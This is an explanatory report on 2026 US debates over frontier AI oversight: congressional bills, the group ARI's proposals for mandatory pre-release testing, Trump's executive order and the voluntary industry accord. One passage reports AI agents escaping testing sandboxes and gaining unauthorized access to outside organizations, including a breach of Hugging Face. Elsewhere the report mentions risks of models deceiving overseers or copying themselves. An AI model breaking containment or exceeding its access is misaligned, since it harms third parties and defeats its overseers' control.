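A separate House bill made more progress. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, on 18 June with bipartisan support. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorize $20 million a year through fiscal year 2032, twice the center's 2026 funding.

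Obernolte called even that sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew his amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money and promised to settle the figure later. Meanwhile, Obernolte was working on a broader draft that would put the center into law and preempt many state AI laws.

S. 3952 was still in committee at the end of August 2026, according to Modern Action, a website that helps people contact lawmakers about bills. The latest step it listed was an order for a corrected reprint of the text. The bill appears to have advanced no further by December, and it will expire when the current session ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

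## ARI's 2026 proposals for mandatory testing before release

In February 2026 Carson endorsed S. 3952, a bill that would leave AI testing voluntary. Ten weeks later he said that voluntary commitments were not enough. In the meantime, Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about cybersecurity and led the White House to consider reviewing frontier models before their release.

Anthropic gave limited access to Mythos through a program called Project Glasswing, rather than offering it to the public, so that companies and the federal government could prepare for the weaknesses such a model might find in their software. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that unauthorized users had gained access anyway. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)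 described this as a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails.

The next day Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, previewed an executive order on the release of frontier models. MacKenzie writes in *ARI applauds White House Move to Oversee AI* that the order might require companies to get government approval before releasing them. Carson called the plan "a promising step in the right direction" but said it would need testing before release, mandatory standards and audits. He added that "voluntary commitments will not cut it" with national security in Silicon Valley's hands.

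### Carson's letter of 11 May

Five days later, Carson wrote to Trump to commend the reported plan and set out in some detail how the review should work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted the letter on its website.

He wanted the government to decide which developers to cover rather than which models. A developer would qualify if it had spent at least $100 million on computing power to train frontier models in the previous 12 months, or if it was a frontier developer that earned at least $500 million a year from AI products and services. Affiliated companies would count together so that a developer could not avoid coverage by splitting itself up.

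Carson's reason was that a system's abilities now depend on computing power and scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, as well as on the model itself. A threshold based only on a model's characteristics could therefore go out of date quickly. He cited a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan on regulating companies instead of models. He also argued that the dollar thresholds would spare small developers.

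The White House was reportedly focusing on cybersecurity, and Carson asked it to add at least chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. He suggested that reviewers might also look at less familiar risks, including models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves, manipulate people or carry out AI research on their own.

Carson thought Congress should eventually create a dedicated agency to do the reviews. Until then, he wanted CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to have at least a technical advisory role, because it already had evaluation experience and agreements with the companies. The national laboratories could help, especially with cybersecurity.

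For immediate enforcement, he proposed steps that Trump could take without Congress:

- NIST and CAISI would write evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats.
- Agencies would make federal contracts conditional on a developer completing the evaluation and "receiving a greenlight for release".
- Developers would have to report on cybersecurity and on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks under Title VII of the Defense Production Act, where those risks mattered to national defense.

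Carson was now asking Trump to again use the power behind Biden's reporting requirement, but for a narrower set of risks. ARI had not asked for this in March 2025. Carson did not mention Biden or Executive Order 14110.

Under these measures, a developer with no federal contracts could still have filed its Title VII reports and released its model without a greenlight. As a longer-term solution, Carson proposed a permanent enforcement office in the Commerce Department that could fine developers for administrative violations and refer false statements or willful crimes to the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department.

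He also asked for incident reporting for both released and unreleased models. The unauthorized access to Mythos showed the need for this, since a check before public release would not have prevented it. He did not say whether reporting should be mandatory.

Part of the letter was about protecting companies from the government. Carson proposed that reviewers step aside when their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company under review. He wanted a public catalog of evaluation methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. He also wanted audits by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress.

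Finally, Carson urged Trump to work with Congress to put the whole system into law, because the work needed more than a "temporary order that can be easily reversed by the next administration". This was ARI's usual argument for a statute, but Carson presented the statute as a way to protect Trump's policy from Trump's successor.

### Comparison with Executive Order 14110

| | Executive Order 14110 | Carson's letter |
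|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A training run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data), or a very large computing cluster | $100 million in yearly frontier training compute, or $500 million in yearly AI revenue |
| **Legal basis** | Title VII of the Defense Production Act | Contract terms and Title VII at first, then a new statute |
| **Duty** | Report on training, security and red-team results | Complete an evaluation and get a greenlight before release, as a condition of federal contracts; report on specified risks |
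| **Durability** | A later president could revoke it, and Trump did | Equally easy to revoke until Congress passed the statute |

The two triggers would sometimes pick out different companies. Suppose that a developer spends $150 million in a year on computing for three frontier models, earns only $20 million, and keeps every training run below 10^26 operations. Carson's test covers it, because $150 million exceeds the spending threshold and the revenue test is only an alternative. The old general threshold does not, because no single run is large enough. (This assumes that the three models count as frontier models, a term the letter did not define.)

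As computing gets cheaper, a company with little revenue might complete a training run above 10^26 operations for $60 million. Carson's test would not cover that company, although Biden's order would have.

### The order of 2 June

The order Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, was weaker than the one Hassett had previewed. It asks developers to voluntarily share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before giving other partners access, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Those partners may get a model well before the public does, as they did with Mythos. The order does not require a license for any model, but it sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

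Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI czar, David Sacks, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) describes the final order as a scaled-back version of that draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the final order nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May. Both could be right if Politico's draft had already been scaled back.

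ARI applauded the order anyway. In Rocco's press release, *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*, Carson said, "The White House is officially Mythos-pilled." He called the measures "positive steps forward" and asked Congress to "make these protections mandatory". ARI had not asked Congress for anything in January 2025, when Trump ended a mandatory requirement.

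Review may have been less voluntary in practice than the order suggests. That June the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Haykel and Bradford Kimball. The paper calls the result "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

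Forlini (2026) also reported in Fortune on 4 August that the White House would share its review framework only with companies that might take part. Rocco wrote for ARI that Carson objected to this, saying a rulebook can restrain AI companies only "if people outside those companies know what the rules are". In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) posted, a coalition asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right supported the request.

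### Should review be voluntary?

The main argument against mandatory review is that it would slow American companies down. In September, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution" and described AI as a race with China that would have no second place, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). BGR argued more modestly that a voluntary framework was "a workable starting point" even for people who disliked the 30-day window.

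Voluntary cooperation had also produced some safeguards by then. Anthropic had limited access to Mythos, and several of its competitors had agreed to government testing that no law required.

Carson drew the opposite conclusion from those agreements. In his May letter, he took them as a sign that the industry was accepting that national security could not rest on "developer discretion alone". That reads a lot into them, since a company can oppose a law but agree to testing because it expects to keep control over the terms.

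Haykel and Kimball made a stronger argument, that each of the three leading developers had walked back or worked around its own safety commitments over the previous two years and that no outside standard had stopped them. They did not specify which commitments they meant, so the claim is hard to check from their article. But the underlying point does not depend on bad faith, because a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them when they become inconvenient. They accepted that developers have the deepest technical expertise and should advise on the rules, but thought the government should make the final decision.

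Events in July gave both authors more evidence for their arguments. An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Carson and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led a letter asking Trump to investigate the OpenAI breach.

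These incidents support ARI's view that companies cannot always contain their systems. They also show a weakness in any policy that focuses on release, because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

### The August blueprint

ARI's most detailed proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by Haykel and Morgan Plummer, was published on 10 August and addresses that weakness. It defines "deployment" to include a developer's internal use of a model as well as its release to others. The proposal is built around three functions it calls standards, assurance and transparency.

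**Standards.** Each covered developer would publish a safety framework that met federal minimum standards. The framework would have to address five kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- automated AI research and development;
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations;
- autonomy, including loss of human control.

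For each one, the developer would explain how it tests its models, what results would trigger a response, and when it would notify the government. The regulator would update the minimum standards periodically. It could change the technical requirements as safety science improved but could not reduce the margin of safety.

The government could also order an emergency halt to development, internal use or release. The order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

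Government examiners would check whether each developer was following its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Haykel and Plummer compare the examiners to the Federal Reserve teams that continuously supervise the largest banks. If a market for independent auditors developed, accredited firms could take over much of the work of checking that developers followed their frameworks, but the government would always judge for itself whether the frameworks were good enough. The auditors' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from any one developer.

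**Transparency.** Developers would report confidentially on how far they had automated their own AI research, both every quarter and within four business days of any major change. Haykel and Plummer single out this automation because it could make every other danger grow faster than regulators can update their standards. The reports would include measures an examiner can verify, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a human reviewed.

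Unlike Carson's letter, the blueprint would require a developer to meet the standards continuously, with the developer's framework setting out when it must stop. The blueprint does not describe a government greenlight for each release.

It also covers fewer companies, because a developer would have to both spend at least $100 million a year on training and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10^26 operations. The developer in the earlier example, with $150 million in spending but no run that large, would be covered by the May test but not by this one. ARI thus brought back the computing threshold that Carson had argued against three months earlier. Haykel and Plummer acknowledge that computing power is an imperfect measure of capability and would have the regulator adjust the threshold regularly, but they do not explain why ARI brought it back.

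Although ARI wants rules that last, the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That is still longer than two presidential terms.

### State laws and the Obernolte-Trahan draft

A federal law on AI could also preempt, or override, state laws. By August 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed laws on frontier AI, so developers had good reason to want a single national rule. Whether ARI would accept one depended on what Congress would replace the state laws with.

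ARI had opposed preempting state AI laws without a federal replacement. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to cut broadband funding for states that had passed them. MacKenzie's *President Signs Preemption Executive Order* quotes Carson predicting that the order would "hit a brick wall in the courts" and complaining that it attacked state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level". In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress preempt state laws and let AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. Carson called this "Mad Max for the AI industry", according to MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws*.

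Under ARI's blueprint, complying with federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal rule covered the same conduct and protected people at least as well. For example, if a state gave developers 24 hours to report an incident and the federal government gave them 72, developers would still have to meet the state's deadline. States could go further than the federal standards, and developers that complied with those standards could still be sued under state law. Haykel and Kimball add that a federal law without mandatory standards and independent checks should not preempt any state law on frontier AI.

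Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) calls it the Great American AI Act. The draft would put the federal testing center into law, which ARI had sought since 2024, but would also override many state AI laws.

ARI opposed the preemption part. With the Alliance for Secure AI, it organized a letter in which more than 200 state lawmakers urged Congress to reject preemption, according to a June item from The Hill in ARI's *In the News*. ARI evidently did not think a permanent testing center was worth losing the state laws. This fits its later conditions, since a center for voluntary testing is a poor substitute for binding state laws. In September, ARI launched a campaign for AI policy in all 50 states.

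### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Each company promised robust internal controls, an independent auditor to assess them, and a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding".

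Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". The text leaves room for a later law, suggesting that "it may make sense to codify these steps". Tom Wheeler (2026) of the Brookings Institution objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

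ARI may have responded to the accord that autumn, but no response is known. The accord falls well short of ARI's published conditions. An outside auditor resembles part of the blueprint's assurance function, but the companies face no federal minimum standards, government examiners or penalties.

Congress does not appear to have made testing mandatory by early December. On 19 November, 26 House members launched a caucus on AI safety and innovation to work on "targeted" legislation. Seven were Republicans, which Smalley thought notable because the White House had steadfastly opposed regulating AI.
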